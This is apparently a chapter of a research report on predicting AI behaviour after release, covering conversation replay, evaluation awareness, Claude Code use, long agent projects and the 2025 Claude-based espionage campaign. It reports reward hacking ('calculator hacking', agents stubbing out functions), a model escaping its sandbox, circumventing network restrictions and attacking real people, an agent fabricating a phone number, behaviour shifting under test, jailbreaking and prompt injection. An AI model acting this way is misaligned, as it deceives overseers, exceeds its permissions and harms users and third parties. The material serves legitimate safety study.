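A simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replay came closer than this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score on the team's formal test was slightly worse. OpenAI emphasises that the replay came closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the replay, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong about behaviours that changed, and nobody knows before release which ones will change. The replay came closer on only 3 of the other 9. Still, a developer who assumes no change will never be warned of one, so the replay is useful even with a similar average score.

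Only the first of the team's two sets of forecasts was registered before GPT-5.4's release. The team then improved its software and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set did not clearly beat either rival. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected mistakes in their figures for both rivals, although this made their own method look less impressive. They say the final comparison with the older tests should not count as confirmation.

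Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to find out where the errors came from. A perfect replay would have reproduced the model's real rates, so any difference had to come from the replay itself. Most of the largest errors came from this source. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. They suspect that the software they used to generate the replies differed from the real product's, and say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should have far fewer large errors.

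### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had searched. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking. The arithmetic may be correct, but the user may trust the answer more because it seems to come from a source.

This was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. Williams and colleagues ran the replay only after GPT-5.1's release, but their auditing software picked out the behaviour, so they conclude that a replay before release would have caught it. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. It does show that replaying old conversations can reveal a new fault even when they contain no example of it, since the new model writes the reply.

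Recognising a fault is easier than estimating how common it will be. Calculator hacking also had the worst GPT-5.4 forecast. The forecast rate was 1.7, compared with GPT-5.2's actual rate of 11, which suggested the problem would fade, but the rate more than tripled.

For GPT-5.4, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They had designed the audit so that they could be 95% confident of catching any new kind that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. That confidence depends on the assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

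### Replaying an agent's work

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chatbot conversations because each step depends on what the agent's tools return. One coding task can involve hundreds of commands, and the files and websites they used may have changed since the original session. An unreleased agent with access to the real tools could also leak data or delete files during the test.

The team therefore had another model imitate the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the result that a real computer would probably have returned. The researchers took about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with a GPT-5.4 coding agent and replayed them with GPT-5.5, to forecast how it would behave inside the company. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

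- the original trajectory, so that it could return the same result when the agent repeated an old command, including errors such as a lost connection;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed-off computer where the simulator could actually run many commands;
- a searchable collection of past commands and their results;
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

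To measure realism, the team showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the start of a trajectory and two possible endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed at random.

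That is a strong result for this judge, but a more capable agent may notice flaws that the judge missed. The simulator can also produce plausible but false outcomes, because it often has to invent what happens when an agent tries something the old agent never tried. The most serious misbehaviour can depend on those outcomes. For example, OpenAI's long-running model got out of its sandbox only because the sandbox had a real weakness.

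When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own agent tasks, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in real use. The team then forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Neither the paper nor the announcement compares that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so the agent version has not yet been shown to predict how a new model will behave.

### Evaluation awareness

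Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is in a test, which is known as evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good behaviour is little evidence of what it will do for customers.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each finished conversation or task and labelled it as real use or a test. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how someone might check or grade its work, which the researchers call metagaming.

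| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional alignment tests | Traditional ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled a test by a separate copy | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% | 0.8% to 29% |

The copy that labelled the records relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled often came from people who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

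The replayed conversations were only slightly more likely to be taken for tests than the real ones. However, GPT-5.2 had taken part in the original conversations itself. A new model would see another model's replies earlier in the conversation and might notice that they did not sound like its own.

Other published figures cover different models and use different measures. Anthropic reported 29% of its own test sessions for Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says Anthropic reported 43% for the later Mythos 5.2, counting only sessions in which readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to something the model did. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

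The 29%, 43% and 96% figures can't be read as a trend because they were measured in different ways. A model may consider that it is in a test, decide that it probably isn't, and carry on as usual. That could count towards AISI's figure but not towards Anthropic's 43%. GPT-5.2's near-100% figure comes from labels that a separate copy of the model gave when asked directly. The copy recognised nearly all of the ability tests, but GPT-5.2 itself never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning during them. The results also depend on how artificial each test looks.

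For a developer, the more important question is how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this for Mythos 5.2. One informal experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single artificial task, so the result is only a first indication.

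Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's agent safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests check how an agent responds to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For instance, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use.

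The most dangerous mistake is for a model to take real people for part of a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

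### Failures too rare for the sample

Developers can count a failure only if it occurs in the sample, however realistic the replay is. As with repeated attempts at a task, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of conversations. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance of seeing it in a sample of one million is 1 − 0.9999999^1,000,000, or about 10%. A 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations.

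The same formula shows how much a clean sample proves. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence, set the chance of a clean sample to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

A million clean conversations therefore can't rule out a failure rate of up to 3 in a million. At that rate, a product that handled a billion conversations could have 3,000 failures. The limit also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ *n*. Deliberate deception may be the hardest kind to detect, because the graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to judge what it intended.

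In practice, OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For agents, the sample of 120,000 trajectories would put the limit at about 1 in 40,000. Some of the behaviour that worried Anthropic is common enough to measure within that limit. Mythos Preview got around network restrictions in about 1 in 10,000 of its training attempts. Behaviour that common would occur about 12 times in 120,000 trajectories if the simulated tools gave the agent the same opportunities.

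Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could oversample risky conversations and then correct the estimate. Suppose a type of failure happens only when an agent handles passwords, and 1% of tasks involve passwords. A million replays of password tasks would contain about as many of these failures as 100 million replays of tasks chosen at random, and the developer would divide the measured rate by 100 to get the overall rate. To use this method, the developer must already know which tasks are risky.

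One rare failure, such as deleting a company database, can do more harm than thousands of common ones, such as needless requests for confirmation. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and other targeted tests, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the method alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### What outsiders can do with public data

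Only the developer has its users' recent conversations. To see how well outsiders could forecast behaviour without them, OpenAI repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to have their conversations published in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The average error was 2.44 with 100,000 WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. A few large errors pull both averages above the median of 1.5. Forecasts from WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better on a given measure, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat conversations also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to the real rate, so old public conversations can expose a fault specific to a new model.

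WildChat does worse mainly because people now use the models differently. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that about two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Few of the conversations resemble an agent's work. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work, as for the rest. Outsiders therefore can't rely on WildChat to forecast how an agent will behave.

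Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, though the difference could be due to chance. The loss was greatest for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know how sure the model was before it answered.

With public data, unlike private data, anyone can run the same conversations through several companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in a comparison based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated alignment audits, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They also suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as overconfidence, in which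 case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious faults.

### What people have not yet asked for

Even the developer's own data leaves out some requests a new model may get, because its users were talking to the old model and knew roughly what it could do. Someone who has seen an agent fail to reconcile a month of invoices stops asking it to. If the next agent can do the job, that person may give it a year of invoices and the login to the company's bank. The old records contain no conversation that begins that way, so replaying them can't show what the new agent would do with the login.

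Use also changes for more ordinary reasons, such as school holidays, elections and new connections to other software. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the product may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues think sampling only the most recent conversations would reduce the resulting forecasting errors. It would not help with requests people start making only after the release.

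In the GPT-5 series, flaws in the replay contributed more to the largest errors than changes in what people asked did. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products, and people used them for similar things. The researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's abilities or tools, when a developer would most want a forecast. Attackers' behaviour is even harder to predict, because they look for whatever the new model makes possible. Developers can try to imagine the new requests and write tests for them, but the public found uses for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that its makers had not planned.

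## Claude Code after release: what users and attackers did with it

Claude Code began in late 2024 as a prototype built by Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, that let a Claude model read files and run commands on his computer. His colleagues soon started using it for their daily programming. Anthropic opened it to outside programmers as a limited preview in February 2025, expecting them to write code with it and hoping to learn from how they did so.

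Users wrote code with Claude Code, but according to Cherny they also used it to research holidays, build slide decks, clear out their email and recover wedding photos from a hard drive. In January 2026 Anthropic launched Cowork, a similar agent for people who don't program, and said that customers' use of Claude Code for non-coding work had prompted it.

None of this required an ability that the tests had missed. An agent that can search folders, edit files and run commands can sort photographs as well as repair a program. But the new uses brought in people who weren't programmers. A programmer can often see that a command is about to delete the wrong folder, while someone who has never opened a command line probably can't. Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, partly to find out whether people without coding experience could direct an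 agent through complex technical work.

### How far people let it run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how closely people supervise the agent. The researchers timed each turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

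Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that the models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It offers three pieces of evidence:

- The longest turns grew steadily. If new abilities had caused the growth, the researchers would have expected a jump with each new model.
- Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.
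- METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Hardly any turns in Claude Code came close to that length.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show how large the overhang is. Steady growth could come from users' increasing trust, as Anthropic suggests, but also from frequent small improvements to the product. Anthropic released better models during the autumn, which could explain the staff's higher success rate and fewer interventions even if there was no unused autonomy. METR's five hours measures how long the work would take a person, and an agent may do it much faster, so Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly. A 50% success rate also gives users who need the work done correctly good reason to supervise the agent closely.

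The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suspects this happened because the number of users doubled in about a month and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks. A measure like this can therefore change a lot while the agent stays the same.

By default, Claude Code asked for permission before each action, but experienced users switched this off more often than beginners. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned it off entirely in about 20% of their sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every step. They may also have been giving it harder tasks, which need more correction.

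Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 12% of its stops, it asked for a missing password or other access. Staff would have wanted the same from the early versions of Mythos Preview that searched for passwords instead of asking.

Anthropic could see much less about agents that other companies build on its models. It can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session, so the researchers had Claude classify about a million individual actions. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) looked irreversible. People were involved in 87% of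 actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex.

No test before release could have produced these figures, because they describe the users as much as the model. They also go out of date when the product changes. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which automates the approval of actions, the default for most individual and team customers. Many of the habits it had measured early that year were responses to the old default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in testing, auto mode caught more dangerous commands than people who reviewed each command. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but notes that auto mode would still have failed to stop the dangerous action in 11% of cases.

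### Two very large programming projects

Two projects from 2026, both run by people at Anthropic, show what the agent could do when an expert gave it much more time and money than most users would.

| | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a new program from scratch | Translate an existing program into another language |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | A pre-release Claude Fable 5, for much of the work |
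| Size | 100,000 lines | 535,496 lines before translation |
| Agents working at once | 16 | About 64 at the peak |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost at customer prices | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes giving 16 agents the task of writing a compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler had to be able to compile the Linux operating system. Each agent ran in a loop, so a new session started and picked another job whenever one was finished. An agent claimed a job by saving a small file with the job's name, so that no two agents did the same work. No agent was in charge of the others, and none had internet access.

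Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because the agents would work towards whatever passed the tests. His help mattered most when the agents began compiling the core of Linux. Until then each agent had been able to fix a different failure, but now all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random few with the agents' compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault lay in those few files, so each agent could look for a different bug.

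The finished compiler could build Linux for three families of processor and passed 99% of most standard test suites. It also had serious faults, including relying on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. GCC produced more efficient programs even with all its optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining problems but did not fully succeed. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

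The project is fairly good evidence of a new ability, because Carlini had set the same task for earlier Claude 4 models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Carlini credits progress in scaffolds as well as models, so Opus 4.6 may not account for all of the improvement. Although he works at Anthropic and had tested the earlier models, he writes that he had not expected the result to be "anywhere near possible so early in 2026". Still, he found the ability by running the experiment himself, so Anthropic didn't need the public to discover it.

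Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Claude Code runs on Bun, and Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it into Rust, and says that they would never have done so.

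In May 2026 he had agents do it. He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For the rest, one agent translated each file and two others looked for errors. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. The first complete translation did not run because it had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed. They then kept working until the code passed all of Bun's existing tests.

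Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and corrected them when they went wrong. Within two minutes of starting on the full set of files, some were undoing changes that others had not yet saved. Later, when he told them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. This resembled the reward hacking that testers see on benchmarks, because the code then compiled but did less. Both times, he changed the agents' instructions and let them repair the code.

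Bun's tests make more than a million individual checks, and Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any. The new version still had 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from the version users receive, so the fault did not appear in the version programmers use for testing. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version. Sumner says Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy of Claude Code.

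Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects to how Sumner checked the result in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He says the same tests had let many bugs through in the old version, and asks why anyone should trust them to check a million lines of unreviewed code. He also argues that some of the gains in speed and size came from work the team could have done in Zig.

Kelley is right that the tests can't show the code is free of faults. They are better evidence that the agents reproduced the old program's behaviour, which was their task, at least for the parts the tests cover. Sumner also says he read a lot of the code next to the original, although one person can't have read a million lines closely in 11 days. Neither man is neutral, since Sumner works for Anthropic and Kelley's language lost a prominent user. But Kelley admits he had not thought the technology was ready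 for this.

Other companies may struggle to repeat Bun's Rust rewrite with AI. Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that they would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Much business software lacks both such an engineer and such tests.

Developers already knew that models could translate code. The port showed that a model could do so across half a million lines, which Sumner had not expected when he began. He used a model that Anthropic had not yet released, so the company knew this before any customer had access and before his July account demonstrated it publicly.

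### Long projects as a method of testing

Projects like these could become a regular form of testing. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) proposes giving an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in the real world. People may help if something unrelated to the ability being tested blocks the agent. Researchers then study the full record of what the agent did instead of relying on a score.

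They argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what an agent can do. A task precise enough for a computer to mark is also precise enough for a developer to train a model on, so a high score may not carry over to ordinary work. Scores can also be too low, because a benchmark counts it as a failure when a website asks the agent to prove that it is human. Testers need many attempts to measure how often an agent succeeds, and a $20,000 project is too expensive to run hundreds of times. One attempt may still be enough to show that the agent can succeed at all.

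For their first trial, the researchers asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the accounts, forms, privacy policy and review process that publishing requires. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of where it kept the login details. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on making and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had reached a decision.

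The record of the run revealed problems that a passing score alone would have hidden. When Apple's form asked for a telephone number, the agent invented one and told nobody, although it had asked for help with the login. The researchers had told the agent that it was being evaluated and that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make up the number. The finished app's sound switch also did nothing. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing because other people could use agents to flood the store with apps.

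The method's main weakness is the small number of cases. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true success rate from 5% to 100%. That is enough to warn Apple that such submissions are possible, but it gives a business very little basis for deciding whether to rely on the agent. One run each also can't show which of two models is better. When testers can afford repeated attempts, Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget.

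Repeating the work exactly is often impossible. Websites change, and a later agent may find an account of the earlier test online. Human help also makes results harder to interpret. With Carlini's compiler, readers have to decide how much credit the agents deserve for getting past the Linux bug. The researchers ask testers to note each intervention and publish the agent's full record so that others can check such judgements. They did this for the app, but almost every earlier project they surveyed lacked at least one basic element, such as a clear statement of what it measured or a record of human help.

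The app trial mostly showed a new use of known abilities. Opus 4.6 could already write simple programs and fill in forms, and the researchers showed that it could combine these skills over ten days with little help. A developer could run the same kind of project before release. Kapoor and colleagues also want developers to give outside testers early access, with legal protection for tests that might otherwise break the terms of service.

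### OpenClaw: tools and memory from outside the lab

The agent that published the app ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that became popular in early 2026. People install it on their own computers, connect it to a model and choose which accounts and tools it may use. It also keeps notes, so the agent can continue a task from one day to the next.

Kapoor and colleagues chose OpenClaw because they could configure it extensively and it could run for a long time. They ran the agent on a virtual machine isolated from their other systems, gave it administrator rights, and let it see the screen and control the interface. They write that they accepted OpenClaw's known security risks to find out how much the agent could do, and that the same risks would probably limit its use elsewhere.

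Some of what they saw came from the combination of model and scaffold. The agent lost the login because it failed to keep track of information over a long task. Partway through the wait for Apple, without being asked, it began writing shorter daily notes and handing the status checks to helper agents, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

Someone can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them. This security risk grows with each account a user connects to the agent. OpenClaw revealed no new ability in the models, but its users combined known abilities in ways that no lab had tested.

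### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be a hacking campaign using Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group working for the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

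The group got past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days the company banned the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked unnoticed.

Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The human operators chose the targets and decided whether to go ahead at the main stages. According to Anthropic's shorter announcement, they made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

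The agent often overstated what it had found, and it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or secrets that were already public. The attackers had to check its claims, as an honest user would. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security specialists soon questioned the account. Investigators of a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders can use to check their systems for the same attacker. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that Anthropic published none. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researchers Daniel Card, who called the announcement a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, who doubted that attackers could get more out of the models than everyone else does. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack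 paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had voiced alarm that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". The day after publishing the announcement, Anthropic corrected its claim that the agent made thousands of requests per second, as the true rate was often several per second.

LeCun's remark is about motives and does little to settle what happened. The missing indicators are a more serious problem because other defenders needed them to confirm the attack and to look for it on their own networks. Still, a company gains little from inventing break-ins carried out with its own product, so the campaign probably happened much as Anthropic describes. The estimate of how much of the work the agent did is less certain because it is based on records that only Anthropic has seen.

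### What the security tests had concluded

Anthropic does not name the models the group used. When it detected the campaign, its newest models were Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released in May. The company had published results for all three before the campaign came to light.

Those results described much of what the attackers would rely on. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* reported that Opus 4 was markedly better than earlier models at finding flaws and carrying out attacks with several steps, but had trouble keeping to a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles. *From Scripts to Strategy*, by the outside tester Irregular, reports that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 hacking challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 25. Opus 4.1 had less testing. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* says the model was too similar to Opus 4 for company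 policy to require new evaluations of its most dangerous abilities, although staff ran some automated tests voluntarily.

The campaign conflicts most clearly with the tests of a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September, after it had detected the campaign. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the model as "very unlikely to enable catastrophic cyber operations". CyberScoop quotes a further conclusion, that the tests had revealed "a critical gap" in the model's ability to carry out mostly autonomous operations from start to finish. *baybar's Shortform* argues that a reader of the card would have thought the campaign impossible, and that deployment therefore teaches developers a great deal about what their models can do.

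The campaign probably didn't use Sonnet 4.5, because it came out too late. This strengthens baybar's point. If testers thought a stronger model couldn't run a mostly autonomous operation, they would hardly have expected an older one to do 80% to 90% of the work in a real one.

The two findings can both be true. The testers wanted to know whether the model could complete difficult operations largely alone, while the attackers supplied their own scaffold, made the main decisions and checked the results, which made up for the model's weakness at long plans. The attackers also relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools, so they did not need the model to do anything especially advanced. They could fail against most of their 30 targets and still get what they wanted from a few. If the critics are right that Anthropic exaggerated the agent's independence, the attack conflicts even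 less with the test results.

Anthropic also acknowledged in the Sonnet 4.5 card that larger token budgets, better scaffolds and repeated attempts might bring out ability that its tests did not fully capture. The company had seen hacking ability double in six months in its evaluations, and it had already reported an operation earlier in 2025 in which criminals used Claude Code under much closer human direction. In September, it was struck by how quickly this had happened at scale.

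The campaign was therefore mostly a new use of known abilities. Anthropic learned from it that a capable group would build a large operation around the agent, and that existing safeguards would not stop the operation before some break-ins succeeded. It could have learned part of this without any victims by giving skilled security testers the agent and 30 simulated organisations, then measuring how many more they broke into than a similar team without the agent. After the campaign, Anthropic improved its detection software and began work on systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier.

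## ChatGPT agent and the dispute over learning from users

Anthropic hoped to learn from the programmers who tried Claude Code, and OpenAI had a similar aim when it released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the public that the agent was experimental, that nobody could predict everything that would go wrong, and that the company needed to start learning from real use. Critics had already objected to releasing products in order to learn from their use, because problems the developer has not yet discovered can harm users and the people around them.

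### What OpenAI launched

ChatGPT agent combined two earlier products, Operator, which clicked and typed on websites, and deep research, which read many sources and wrote reports. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI suggested asking it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, or to book a trip. It could read a user's email and calendar and act on websites where the user had logged in. At first, only paying subscribers could use it, with 400 messages a month on the Pro plan and 40 on the others.

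OpenAI said that the agent's extra tools and wider audience made it riskier overall than Operator. It paid particular attention to prompt injection, the name for attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads, such as invisible text on a recipe page telling it to copy the user's bank statement into a form. The system card compares how often the new agent and the latest version of Operator behaved safely:

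| Test in the system card | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on a web page | 95% | 89% |
| Did not leak data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Did not fetch private data and leak it | 67% | 75% |
| Refused risky financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 98% |

The new agent was better at ignoring planted instructions in general, but anywhere from slightly to clearly worse when the attacker wanted the user's data. These figures are for the model alone, while the product also had filters, monitoring and requests for confirmation. In tests, the agent always asked before completing a payment. OpenAI switched off the agent's memory of past conversations, restricted what its terminal could download, and made it pause on sensitive websites when the user stopped watching. OpenAI said it might revisit these limits.

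Altman's warning went further than the launch page. According to PC Gamer, he said he would describe the agent to his own family as "cutting edge and experimental", and would not yet use it for high-stakes tasks or with a lot of personal information. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* quotes him advising users to give the agent only the access a task requires, and defending the launch on the grounds that OpenAI should begin "learning from contact with reality". The warning was candid but fit poorly with the advertised uses, because an agent needs a good deal of personal information to prepare someone for client meetings or book their travel.

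### The precautionary rating for biology

OpenAI also rated the agent "High" for biological and chemical risk, the first of its products to get that rating, as Fortune (2025) reported. The rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it.

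The test results were mixed. SecureBio gave the agent ten biology questions that required a thorough literature search. The agent answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions, it did no better than o3. During two other tests, the agent's behaviour appeared to change. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long search, and it scored below o3. Those scores may understate its normal ability.

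Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. But it also gave wrong details that could lead a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

OpenAI was right to add the safeguards without waiting for proof, given how uncertain the evidence was. One program checked whether each conversation was about biology and sent those that were to a reasoning model, which classified the answer as dangerous or not. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model flagged 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to miss fewer real dangers. It also invited selected researchers to look for ways around the safeguards after launch, in return for rewards.

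In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised both the early rating and the plan to keep monitoring the agent. The rating shows that a developer can act on a suspected danger before any user has demonstrated it.

### The flaws that government testers found

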